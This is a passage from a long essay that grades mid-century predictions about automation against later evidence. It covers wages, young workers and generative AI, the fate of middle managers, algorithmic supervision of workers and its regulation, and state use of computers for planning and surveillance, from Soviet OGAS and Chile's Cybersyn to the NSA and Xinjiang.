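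The evidence that automation harmed wages is stronger. Acemoglu (2022) attributes 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to the automation of work done by people who specialised in routine tasks. The underlying study divided workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as age, sex and education, and measured how much of each group's routine work was in industries that were automating. People without a college education lost most, and the losses were mainly in the bottom 70% of the wage distribution. The study used falls in an industry's labour share as a sign of automation, so its estimate may include the effects of weaker unions or less competition between employers.

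Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that firms have most reason to automate jobs that pay more than the same workers could earn elsewhere. A machinist on a good union wage then loses both because fewer employers want his skill and because his next job lacks the union premium. He still finds work, though at lower pay, whereas Wiener pictured people with nothing to sell.

The losses also came later than Wiener's timetable suggested. Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* describes research on industries adopting automation. From 1947 to 1987 machines displaced workers from 17% of jobs on average, but new kinds of work made up for this by adding 19%. From 1987 to 2016 displacement was similar, at about 16%, but new work added only about 10%.

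Labour's share of income has fallen too, from around 65% of output in American nonfarm business in the 1950s to around 54% in 2025. Average pay can still rise when labour's share falls. If output per worker doubles while the share falls from 65% to 55%, for example, average pay rises by about 69%. But the decline does mean that business owners received more of the gains. Economists disagree about how much of the decline was due to machines and how much to the growth of very large, profitable companies.

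Robots explain at most a small part of the fall in work among men aged 25 to 54, though the fall resembles what Wiener forecast. About 97% of these men were working or looking for work in the mid-1950s, against roughly 89% in recent years, and men without degrees account for most of the fall. The decline began before the first industrial robot. Even if all 400,000 jobs lost to robots had belonged to men of this age, that would be about 0.6% of such men, compared with a fall of eight percentage points. Other kinds of automation probably contributed, as did poor health, disability benefits and criminal records, each of which can keep a man out of work after a factory closes.

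### Trade, ageing and schooling

Trade is the largest rival explanation for the lost factory jobs. According to leading estimates, Chinese import competition eliminated 2 million or more American jobs between 1999 and 2011, at least five times the estimate for robots. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because computers and better communications also helped companies manage suppliers overseas.

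When a workforce ages, the loss of workers can cause automation rather than result from it. According to Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo treat an ageing population as a leading indicator of automation, especially in industries that rely on middle-aged workers. A factory that installs robots because its welders are retiring may have fewer welders and more robots without having dismissed anyone.

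Wiener treated the average person's attainments as fixed, but many children of people in repetitive jobs went on to learn other skills. About a third of American adults over 25 had finished high school in 1950, and more than nine in ten have now. People without a diploma are now a much smaller and more disadvantaged group, so comparing their wages across the decades exaggerates how badly a typical person fared.

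### Young workers and generative AI

Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images, has revived the question because it can do some office tasks that nobody has written rules for. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or perform.

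Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

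Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people, and departures rose little. Michael had foreseen this in 1962, when he wrote that one of cybernation's chief effects was "not to hire rather than to fire", and that the damage would therefore be slow to appear. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found a similar pattern in France. Permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others. Contract terminations were also falling, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively was similar to that at other firms.

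It is less certain whether AI caused the American gap. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the rate rises started but before ChatGPT was released. Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers, since they learn more slowly away from colleagues. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their analysis, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024, which is a more plausible date for an effect of AI than 2022.

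Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them. They acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they control for education and is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and they do not claim to have measured a causal effect. Their evidence makes AI a likely contributor, but it probably doesn't account for the full 19%.

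Several other studies find little effect. According to SIEPR, after 2022 unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. A large Danish study found that AI had rearranged people's tasks but had not yet changed their hours, earnings or employment. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among US graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included those who wanted a job but were not searching, but it still had not risen significantly.

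These results can be reconciled, because a graduate who cannot find a programming job and works in a shop instead lowers employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. The national effect also seems small so far. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June, in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*, that Goldman Sachs economists estimated AI was eliminating a net 11,000 American jobs a month. That is about 132,000 jobs a year, or less than 0.1% of all payroll jobs.

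### Is this what Wiener meant?

The losses among young workers fit part of Wiener's forecast, in which routine judgement would lose its value while the skilled administrator survived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that these losses are concentrated in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach in a classroom. Experienced staff also have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, and their employment has grown faster in occupations that rely on it. A firm that keeps its senior programmers but hires fewer juniors is following much the same pattern Wiener expected.

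But a beginner in software hardly fits Wiener's description of a person of "mediocre attainments". The job often requires a degree, while many people with less schooling do physical work that AI barely affects. Beginners' basic pay has not collapsed either, because employers have responded by hiring fewer of them.

Experiments also suggest that AI can make inexperienced workers more valuable. In one large call centre, an AI assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% overall and by 30% among novices and less skilled agents, while the best agents gained nothing. An employer could respond by hiring more novices, because each is more productive, or fewer, because each can handle more calls. The result depends on how much more of the service customers want.

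By mid-2026, AI had probably begun to make some of the routine judgement of early-career office workers less valuable. Wiener's larger claim, that the average person would have nothing to sell, still cannot be judged.

| Claim | Direction | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine decisions lose value while skilled scientists and administrators survive (Wiener, 1948) | Hit | No mark | No mark |
| Demand for purely repetitive factory labour ceases (Wiener, 1954) | Hit | Miss | No mark |
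| Manual and white-collar work both affected (Wiener, 1954) | Hit | No mark | No mark |
| Farm labourers protected from the full pressure of machinery (Wiener, 1954) | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
| Routine office jobs disappear (Michael, 1962) | Hit | Miss | Partial hit |
| Shops need fewer and fewer sales clerks (Michael, 1962) | Miss | No mark | Miss |
| Computers identify fingerprints within 20 years (Michael, 1962) | Hit | No mark | Hit |
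| Fingerprint computers eliminate bank tellers (Michael, 1962) | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Service industries cannot absorb displaced workers (Michael, 1962) | Miss | No mark | Miss |
| Professionals stay overworked (Michael, 1962) | Hit | No mark | Hit |
| Only a moderate need for more professionals once computers help them (Michael, 1962) | Miss | No mark | No mark |
| Machines reduce hiring more than they cause firing (Michael, 1962) | Hit | No mark | No mark |

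## Did computers take over management?

In 1948, Wiener expected skilled administrators to keep their jobs even as machines took over routine decisions. Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler pointed out in 1958 that many administrators also spend their days making routine decisions. Their article, "Management in the 1980's", was one of the first to use the phrase "information technology". Readers dismissed its forecast in the 1970s, admired it in the 1980s and had good reason to doubt it again after that.

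### Four predictions for the 1980s

Leavitt and Whisler started from what had already happened to factory workers. Industrial engineers had taken over the planning of an hourly worker's job and left him to carry it out. Computers would let firms do the same to managers. Michael quoted their four predictions in 1962:

1. Planning would move from a number of middle managers to new specialists, such as operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan things like stock and production. Middle managers' jobs would become highly structured, with rules covering much of their day-to-day work.
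2. Large industrial firms would recentralise, and top managers would do a larger share of the innovating and planning.
3. Middle management would split. Some jobs would lose status and pay because they required less skill and independence, while others would move up into top management.
4. The line between the top and the middle would become as hard to cross as the line between hourly workers and their supervisors.

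These predictions ran against the trend in 1958, when big American companies were handing decisions down to their divisions and hiring many middle managers to keep track of them. Leavitt and Whisler also suggested that top managers would be keener to try the technology the more middle managers it could replace. Later graders often treated a decline in middle management as the main prediction, though it was not one of the four numbered ones.

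Michael thought that most displaced factory and clerical workers might retrain without losing much status, but that displaced managers had few places to go. Firms without computers would have to buy them to stay competitive, the government was already buying them, and there were few jobs in top management. Sales or a post abroad would suit only a few. Michael wrote of the "demise or downgrading" of the whole group and wondered how that would affect advertising in *The New Yorker*. He offered little evidence beyond the long quotation from Leavitt and Whisler, so his agreement adds little support to their forecast.

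Herbert Simon's 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which looked ahead to 1985, extended his comparative-advantage argument from bookkeepers and stenographers to executives. If a computer were a hundred times faster than an executive at choosing investments but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, the firm should leave the grievances to the executive.

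According to Langlois, Simon expected that managers would be needed less as supervisors and that workers would shift towards design, management and personal service. Langlois thinks Simon's essay has held up remarkably well. He is right about the shift of workers, since manufacturing's share of American payroll jobs fell from about 28% in 1960 to 18% in 1985, while service and professional jobs grew.

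### One forecast, four verdicts

Eight years after making his 1958 predictions, Leavitt revisited them with Klahr in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*. They reported that computers had taken over many routine jobs and some of the judgement in stock control and production scheduling, but that middle managers in charge of operations had "not been swept away". Information was becoming more centralised, but it was not obvious that decisions were, because some firms let people at every level draw on the central store. Klahr and Leavitt declined to defend the 1958 article, remarking only that 1966 was not 1986, which was fair because the predictions still had more than twenty years to run.

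The technology was also less capable than its promoters claimed. The historian Thomas Haigh describes how, from 1959, consultants, computer makers and companies' own administrative experts promoted a "totally integrated management information system" that would give executives facts about every part of the firm. Nobody managed to build one in the 1960s. A computer of the 1950s could hold a simple program, a few running totals and one record at a time, so a payroll might need ten or twenty separate runs through the tapes. It could not report on the whole company whenever an executive asked. The administrative experts also stood to gain from the idea, because central control over divisional managers would have raised their own standing.

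Meanwhile, firms kept hiring managers. In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, Peter Drucker recalled in the 1970s that experts had expected middle management to disappear by 1980. He thought few predictions had been "disproven so fast and so completely", because a boom in middle management began just as the predictions were circulating and lasted twenty years. The boom was also evidence against Leavitt and Whisler's forecast, although they had never predicted that middle management would disappear. Drucker's later essay *Slimming Management's Midriff* adds that in many companies the layers between the first-line supervisor and the top had grown three or four times faster than sales.

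Other judgements from those years depended on what people meant by automation. *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, an opinion piece in *Management Science*, answered yes if automation meant systems planning or using any mathematics beyond simple arithmetic. Almost any large company could have met that standard. *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment*, a 1977 report, more usefully concluded that senior managers were in no imminent danger, but that computer systems had substantially altered or replaced many managerial functions.

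In the 1980s, recession and foreign competition led large American companies to cut managers. By one estimate, they shed more than a million managers and staff professionals after 1979. A 1988 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, which had published the original predictions, called them visionary. Its examples included an oil company that had cut its management by 40% and a manufacturer that had cut its middle management by 30%. In both, new computer systems did much of the reporting and coordinating that managers used to do. But the article also noted that the remaining managers often had more to decide than before, because small computers had improved information at every level, which Leavitt and Whisler had missed.

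Rockart and Short were less sure. In *Information Technology and the New Organization* (1988), they wrote that the effect of computers on firms had puzzled academics and practitioners for two decades and still did.

By 1988, Drucker had changed his mind. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 1993) cites his forecast from that year that the United States would lose more than 60% of its middle managers. Instead, the number of American managers, supervisors and their support staff grew by 90% between 1983 and 2014, according to Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016). Total employment grew by about 45% over the same period.

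The mark for "fewer middle managers" therefore depends heavily on when somebody awards it:

| Year of grading | What a grader could see | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Little effect on middle managers yet | Too early |
| 1970s | About twenty years of growth | Miss |
| 1988 | Large companies cutting managers | Hit |
| 2014 | 90% more managers and support staff than in 1983 | Miss |

Leavitt and Whisler made their forecast in 1958 about the 1980s, so a fair test compares 1958 with the end of 1989. Admirers of the forecast in 1988 instead measured from the peak around 1979. If a company doubles its middle management and then cuts it by a third, it has a third more middle managers than it started with. American employers as a whole had far more managers in 1989 than in 1958, so the forecast of fewer middle managers was wrong even when it looked most accurate.

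### Who controlled the computer

Counting managers does not show how computers affected their numbers, because firms also grew, merged and ran into trouble for other reasons. Pinsonneault and Kraemer reviewed sixteen studies that tried to isolate the effect, and found that some reported computers increasing the number of managers while others reported a decrease.

Seven studies suggested that computers reduced middle management. Whisler interviewed people at 19 insurance companies and found fewer levels of managers and more centralized decisions, though he was not a neutral judge. Another study found that industries that invested more in information technology between 1975 and 1985 employed fewer managers, though the full effect took up to five years to appear.

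The other nine studies suggested the reverse. At one shoe manufacturer, new systems for merchandising and production planning cut clerical staff by 17% and increased managerial staff by more than 22%. Among 110 manufacturers in New Jersey, automating administrative work was associated with more levels of management and more managers. Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought these nine studies were somewhat stronger because they covered more industries and used more systematic methods. They still declined to draw a firm conclusion, partly because hardly any of the sixteen studies had defined "middle manager".

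They suggested that the answer depended partly on who controlled the computers. Top managers want to save money and have reason to distrust subordinates who can withhold or slant information, so they will tend to replace those subordinates with computers. Middle managers' pay and prestige depend on the size of their departments, so they will tend to use computers to justify more staff. In New Jersey, decisions moved down where the plants had their own computers and up where head office had them.

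The other was what the middle managers did. In a centralised firm they mostly pass information along and apply rules, which a computer can do. In a decentralised firm they make more of the awkward decisions that nobody can reduce to rules. Combining the two gives four expected results:

| | Top managers control computing | Middle managers control computing |
|---|---|---|
| Other decisions centralised | Clear fall in middle managers | Small rise |
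| Other decisions decentralised | Small fall | Clear rise |

Pinsonneault and Kraemer first tested this on a highly centralised gas distributor with about 1,400 employees, which had indeed reduced its middle management. But the government had deregulated the gas industry in 1986 and the company's profits had fallen sharply, so it had a strong reason to cut managers with or without computers.

Their larger test, *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997), used a survey of 155 city governments. It compared each city's use of information technology with the size of its middle management, taking into account how centralised its general and computing decisions were. More technology went with fewer middle managers in centralised cities and with more in decentralised ones. This supports the theory, but it is only a correlation. A mayor already determined to shrink the bureaucracy, for example, might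 centralise decisions and buy computers as part of the same plan. Cities also do not face the competition that firms do.

If the theory is right, Leavitt and Whisler assumed the conditions in only one column of the table. In 1958 computers were so expensive that headquarters would normally own them, and the two did not foresee that a department head would one day be able to buy one with petty cash.

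### Did large firms recentralise?

Forecasters had disagreed from the beginning about whether computers would centralise firms. Zannetos and Sertel's *Computerized Management Information Systems and Organizational Structures* lists several writers besides Leavitt and Whisler who expected them to. It places Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had come to management from designing feedback controls, on the other side.

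Brynjolfsson's (1991) model in *Information Technology and the 'New Managerial Work'* supports Forrester. In it, computers automate routine tasks but also produce more information than the people at the top can absorb, so firms do better to delegate decisions and pay people by results. A more recent model by Mustafa Dogan, Alexandre Jacquillat and Pinar Yildirim, described in Fair Observer (2024), challenges the assumption that technology will give lower-level managers more authority.

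A study of manufacturers in the United States and Europe by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues suggests that whether computers centralize authority depends on the kind of technology. Plants tended to have more authority where software gave their managers better information about local operations, and less where networks made it easier to consult headquarters. A firm that installs both may become more or less centralized.

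The recentralisation forecast therefore has to be set aside. Leavitt and Whisler were right if recentralisation means that headquarters can see and monitor more, but their wording suggests they meant that headquarters would make more of the decisions, and the evidence on that is divided.

The other three predictions are easier to judge. Specialists and their programs did take over much of the planning of stock and production before 1990, but most middle managers' jobs did not become highly structured. Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite a 1987 survey of 75 middle managers at 14 organisations, in which respondents felt that office automation had made their work more demanding and interesting and had given them more freedom.

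Middle management also split to some extent. When a radio and television manufacturer computerised its production scheduling, the middle managers who controlled access to the system gained influence, while the system limited the discretion of managers who depended on it. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf found that in about 300 large American firms the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four in 1986 to about seven in 1998. The third prediction was therefore right in direction, although there is little evidence on the managers who lost ground.

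Rajan and Wulf also found that the number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by about a quarter, which is hard to reconcile with a sharper division between top and middle managers. Large American firms did recruit a larger share of their chief executives from outside, about 26% in the 1990s compared with 15% in the 1970s, but most were still promoted from within.

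### Software as supervisor

None of this research covered algorithmic management, which has become the most common way for computers to manage people. In algorithmic management, software assigns, monitors, evaluates or disciplines workers. The managers often stay, but the software takes over part of their supervision.

A ride-hailing app carries out the whole sequence. The driver's phone reports where the car is. The software picks a driver for each trip, sets the fare and gives the driver a few seconds to accept. Passengers rate the trip afterwards, and the system records ratings, complaints and cancellations. A driver whose rating falls too low gets warnings and can then lose access to the app, which has much the same effect as being fired.

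In many warehouses, a handheld scanner directs the worker to the next shelf and records the time of every scan. Software compares the worker's pace with a target and adds up the gaps. Documents from a labour dispute at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, made public in 2019, showed that the company's system could generate warnings and dismissals for low productivity without a supervisor's input. The warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in just over a year. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system.

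This is the feedback that Wiener described for the gun, with the worker in the gun's place.

Software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers is now common. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, published in 2025, found that 90% of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures include firms that only use software to log working hours, so they overstate how often software makes the important decisions. Most of the managers thought the tools improved their own decisions, but nearly two-thirds had at least one worry, such as not knowing who was accountable for a bad decision.

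Workers report less of it. In a European Commission survey of about 70,000 workers, also from 2025, 37% said their employer digitally monitored their working hours, and about a quarter said software automatically allocated their working time. The gap makes sense because a firm that uses a tool may use it in only one department.

### What the law allows

The European Union has gone furthest in restricting these systems. Its general data protection law, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, with some exceptions. Employers can try to get round the rule by having someone approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that people had played little more than a symbolic part in Uber's decisions to cut several drivers off from its app.

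A 2024 directive on platform work sets more specific rules. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The directive covers only people who work through digital platforms, so it doesn't protect most warehouse or office staff.

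The EU's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has banned software that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. It also classes as high-risk any system that evaluates workers or helps decide whether to promote or dismiss them. This brings duties such as having people oversee the system and telling workers about it. Those duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027.

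The United States has no comparable federal law. Since 2022 California has required large warehouses to tell workers their quotas, and it forbids quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet. Several other states have since passed similar laws. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people.

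### AI agents and the old argument

By 2026 some firms were trying to replace the managers as well. Fair Observer describes an earlier round of cuts in 2023, known as "the flattening", in which technology companies removed middle managers they had hired in large numbers during the pandemic. The earlier hiring largely explains those cuts without AI. In February 2026, however, the payments company Block cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000, and its head, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as the reason. He argued that spring that companies have layers of managers largely to pass information along, and that AI could now do this instead. His reasoning resembles Leavitt and Whisler's. But companies that cut jobs have an interest in crediting new technology, because investors prefer that explanation to over-hiring.

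AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, have also begun to manage people directly on a very small scale. In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs put one in charge of a shop in San Francisco, where it advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. One experimental shop is little evidence of how well such agents would run an ordinary business.

Few of the mid-century forecasters imagined software supervising workers who kept their jobs. Michael came close to identifying the motive when he wrote that a smaller staff would spare managers from dealing with long coffee breaks, union negotiations and human error. But he thought firms would get rid of the workers. Many firms have instead kept them and automated their supervision, which is often cheaper than building a machine that can pick a toothbrush off a shelf.

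Klahr and Leavitt came closest to describing how computers would direct work. They compared a company to a large computer program, in which an "executive program" allocates work to smaller routines, checks for errors, interrupts one task and starts another. They also listed the ways to combine people and machines. In one, a machine processes information and directs a person who supplies the eyes, hands and muscles. Their examples were an astronaut under computer control and a farmer whom computers tell when to sow and reap. That is a good description of a warehouse picker with a scanner. But they presented this arrangement as a logical possibility and did not predict that it would spread, so it does not count as a correct forecast.

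Simon's expectation of less supervision is hard to grade for the same reason. A ride-hailing company needs very few human supervisors per driver, yet its app monitors drivers more closely than most foremen could. Whether Simon was right depends on whether software counts as supervision, so the claim has to be set aside.

| Claim | Direction | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning moves to specialists and middle managers' jobs become highly structured by the 1980s (Leavitt and Whisler, 1958) | Hit | Miss | Hit |
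| Large firms recentralise by the 1980s (Leavitt and Whisler, 1958) | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
| Middle management splits, with some jobs rising and others sinking, by the 1980s (Leavitt and Whisler, 1958) | Hit | No mark | Hit |
| Line between top and middle hardens by the 1980s (Leavitt and Whisler, 1958) | Miss | No mark | Miss |
| Fewer middle managers by the 1980s (implied by Leavitt and Whisler, 1958) | Miss | No mark | Miss |
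| Less need for managers as supervisors by 1985 (Simon, 1960) | Set aside | Set aside | Set aside |
| Workers shift towards design, management and personal service by 1985 (Simon, 1960) | Hit | No mark | Hit |
| Demise or downgrading of middle managers by 1982 (Michael, 1962) | Miss | No mark | Miss |

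## Did computers give states and elites more control over people?

In a December 1948 article in *Le Monde*, Père Dubarle imagined a state that could use computers to manage a whole population, whereas the software that times a warehouse picker's scans controls one workforce. He explained how computing could become political power and why it might not. Wiener quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* but disagreed with part of it.

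### A game the state always wins

Dubarle began with machines that engineers had already built or could sketch, such as the predictor that aimed anti-aircraft guns and a machine that would play chess better than an average player. A governing machine would collect facts about production, markets and opinion, and use people's average psychology to predict what was likely to happen next. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by a French group that campaigns against new technology, reprints almost all of the original article, which differs in a few places from Wiener's English version. In the French, the machine also takes into account the possible "mesures", which most naturally means the steps a government could take. Wiener's version refers instead to measurable quantities. Dubarle probably had in mind a machine that would help choose policies as well as make forecasts.

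He then drew on game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of choosing a strategy against opponents who are choosing theirs. With the machine, the state would be the best-informed player in every field and the only one coordinating all the moves. Without needing violence, it could limit everyone else to two options, almost immediate ruin or cooperation with the plan.

If traders hoard coffee hoping for a shortage, a state that knows how much each has stored and borrowed can sell its own coffee in the week their loans fall due. The price drops, the hoarders go bankrupt, and the next year's traders follow the state's plan.

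Dubarle doubted that this would work for long, because people react to the results of the game and so change its rules. The surviving traders might store their coffee under a cousin's name, making the state's figures wrong. His example was the American election of the previous month. Gallup's final poll had put Thomas Dewey five points ahead of Harry Truman, who won by more than four.

Dubarle saw only two conditions that could make prediction stable. Either the mass of players is ignorant and skilled players exploit this, or people are willing to leave their decisions to a few leaders. Wiener translated Dubarle's word *inconscience* as "ignorance", but it is closer to unawareness. Unaware people may have the facts and still not notice that anyone is playing against them. Dubarle feared a single World State built on one of these conditions.

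### Wiener's answer

Wiener thought the machine was far too crude to take over by itself, but he feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use it to increase their control over everyone else. He wrote that politicians could also do much the same damage without a computer, by governing through techniques that ignored what people are capable of.

Wiener thought the variety of human behaviour had so far protected people, because machines could not cope with it. He had already given a technical reason in *Cybernetics*, in a passage quoted by TECFA, an educational technology unit at the University of Geneva. He argued that social statistics cover too short a period of stable conditions. For example, figures for the steel industry before the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap, are of little use for understanding the industry after it. This is close to Dubarle's objection,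 because the rules change before anyone can observe enough under them.

But control does not always require good forecasts. Rindzevičiūtė (2021), in *The Cybernetic Prediction*, stresses that prediction in Wiener's sense depends on feedback, with the predictor constantly adapting to a world that nobody can fully know in advance. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. Similarly, a government that quickly sees what people are doing and reacts may control them even if it can't predict well what they will do next.

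Wiener also used Dubarle's phrase more broadly than Dubarle did. By 1954 he was writing that a sort of *machine à gouverner* was already operating on both sides of the Cold War, consisting of officials who used game theory to make policy. Almost any government with a planning staff would meet that broader definition, so the grading here uses Dubarle's.

### Michael's computerised government

In 1962 Michael applied similar worries to ordinary administration. The US government was then using 524 computers and was the biggest customer for new ones. He argued that only a government could afford or use the surveys and machines needed to analyse a whole society, so it would hold information that nobody else had. Even if opposition parties obtained the same data and programs, he thought, most people could not judge which program was better. He added that secrecy about nuclear strategy already kept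 the layman from "finding out what he probably would not be able to understand anyway".

Michael predicted that planners would come to prefer goals that a computer could handle, and that the individual might be "completely swallowed up in statistics". He expected that in twenty years there would be a governing élite and a public that accepted it.

The last claim is the easiest to test. In 1964 about three-quarters of Americans told pollsters that they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. Only about a quarter said so in 1980, and 17% in 2025. Such low trust is hardly popular acceptance of an élite, though people can obey a government they distrust.

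### Two attempts to steer an economy

Soviet officials already set production targets for the whole economy, so they had an obvious use for a governing machine. Colonel Anatoly Kitov, a specialist in military computing, proposed a network of underground computer centres that would serve the armed forces in wartime and process economic data in peacetime. Gerovitch explains in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union* that the military refused to share its computers with civilians.

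In 1962 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a computer network that became known by its Russian initials, OGAS. A centre in Moscow would connect to as many as 200 regional centres and 20,000 local terminals over telephone lines. Glushkov warned that if planning stayed on paper, the planning bureaucracy would have to grow almost fortyfold by 1980.

On 1 October 1970 he asked the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, to pay for the full system. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, state plans would still have set output, but computer models would have sped up decisions, and electronic money might have followed. He estimated the cost at 100 billion roubles or more. The Politburo turned him down, and the 1971 party congress endorsed only separate local systems.

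The finance minister had seen OGAS as a threat because a rival agency would have run it. Benjamin Peters, who wrote a history of the project, told CaMP Anthropology that the economic ministries were free to pursue their own interests and resisted reforms that threatened them. In ASEEES's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, he says the reformers' models could not easily account for the informal dealings on which the economy ran. Times Higher Education's *How Not to Network a Nation*, a review of his book, suggests that the launch of Arpanet, the American forerunner of the internet, doomed the project in 1969. The ministries' resistance is the better explanation, since Kitov had met the same kind of resistance a decade earlier.

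Dubarle had treated the state as a single player, but the Soviet state was made up of numerous players, many of whom had good reasons to hide information from the others.

Chile's attempt was much smaller, and part of it worked. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer helping to run the nationalisation of industry under President Salvador Allende, wrote to Stafford Beer for advice. Beer had long looked for ways to keep an organisation stable while leaving its parts independent. He had described a "Liberty Machine", a set of control rooms in which officials would see fresh information and act on it without waiting for the bureaucracy.

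The result was Project Cybersyn, whose four parts Medina describes in *Project Cybersyn*. Telex machines, which send typed messages, would carry daily figures from the factories to Santiago. The team found 400 unused machines in storage. Statistical software on the one mainframe available would check whether each new figure was a passing oddity or the start of a trend. It was supposed to flag the few factories in trouble so that the government did not have to watch them all. The other two parts were an economic simulator for trying out policies and a control room where officials would discuss the results.

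In October 1972 truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where fuel was short, and Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. *Project Cybersyn*, a sceptical page on the website Bactra, argues that the network was the only useful part of the system and that telegrams would have done as well. It seems right that the software and the control room were not useful, but the strike also showed how much a government can do with fresh information and no forecasts.

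Beer believed he was giving workers more power, and he wanted them to build the models of their own factories. The opposition saw the project as a new form of surveillance. Nobody found out who was right, because the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 and the project ended with his government.

Both cases support Dubarle's view that no such machine was close, but neither tests whether a state with a finished one would beat every other player.

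### Files on everyone

In 1965 a committee of American social scientists proposed a National Data Center to bring together statistical records held by different federal agencies. The economists behind it wanted better research. Critics saw that a computer able to match a person's records could also produce a file on that person. Representative Cornelius Gallagher held hostile hearings in 1966. Congress never funded the centre, and in 1974 it passed the Privacy Act, which limits how agencies share personal records.

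The warning led to a delay and some legal protection, but it did not keep agencies' files separate. Gallagher acted before anyone had built anything. However, Paul Baran, an engineer who had helped to invent computer networking, testified at the hearings that connecting many separate computers could create the same danger. Agencies began matching one another's files by computer in the late 1970s, which exceptions in the Privacy Act allowed them to do.

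France had a similar dispute in the 1970s and passed its own data protection law in 1978. Two years later, a contributor to *Le Monde*, reprinted by Pièces et main d'œuvre, wrote that the average French person appeared in 200 files. He called for a right to be forgotten, which European courts and law recognised in the 2010s.

Michael was right that governments would keep important information to themselves. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the US National Security Agency had received copies of international telegrams for three decades, and had used computers to pick out messages about people on a watch list. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told a Senate committee that the agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Three months later the contractor Edward Snowden disclosed that it was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls.

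It is less clear how much control this gave the government. The phone records showed who had called whom and for how long. A federal privacy board that studied the programme found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

China has come closer to Dubarle's machine, but it has no national "social credit score" of the kind many Western news stories describe. Researchers who have read the regulations describe a patchwork of company ratings, local experiments and blacklists. The best-known blacklist is for people who fail to obey court judgments, and by mid-2019 the authorities had refused them about 27 million air tickets. The penalty is harsh for debtors, but imposing it does not require a computer that predicts behaviour.

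Police in China's western region of Xinjiang have used a computer system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, that combined checkpoint records, phone data and reports from officials. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app in 2019 and found that it sent officers instructions to investigate people for such things as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. According to leaked official documents, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which they called education and training, and detained another 706 on criminal charges.

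Xinjiang's system fits Wiener's warning closely, because officials used it against people under their rule. It fits Dubarle's less well, because he imagined a state so well informed that it would not need violence, whereas Xinjiang's system identified people for the police to lock up. There is also little sign that the system predicted anything accurately, but a government can tolerate many false alarms when the harm falls on the people detained.

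Elsewhere in China, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition technology. Police bought more of it after protests, and places where they had bought more later had fewer protests under conditions that would normally lead to them. This is the best statistical evidence that AI has strengthened a government's control over its population.

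### How well can anyone predict or persuade?

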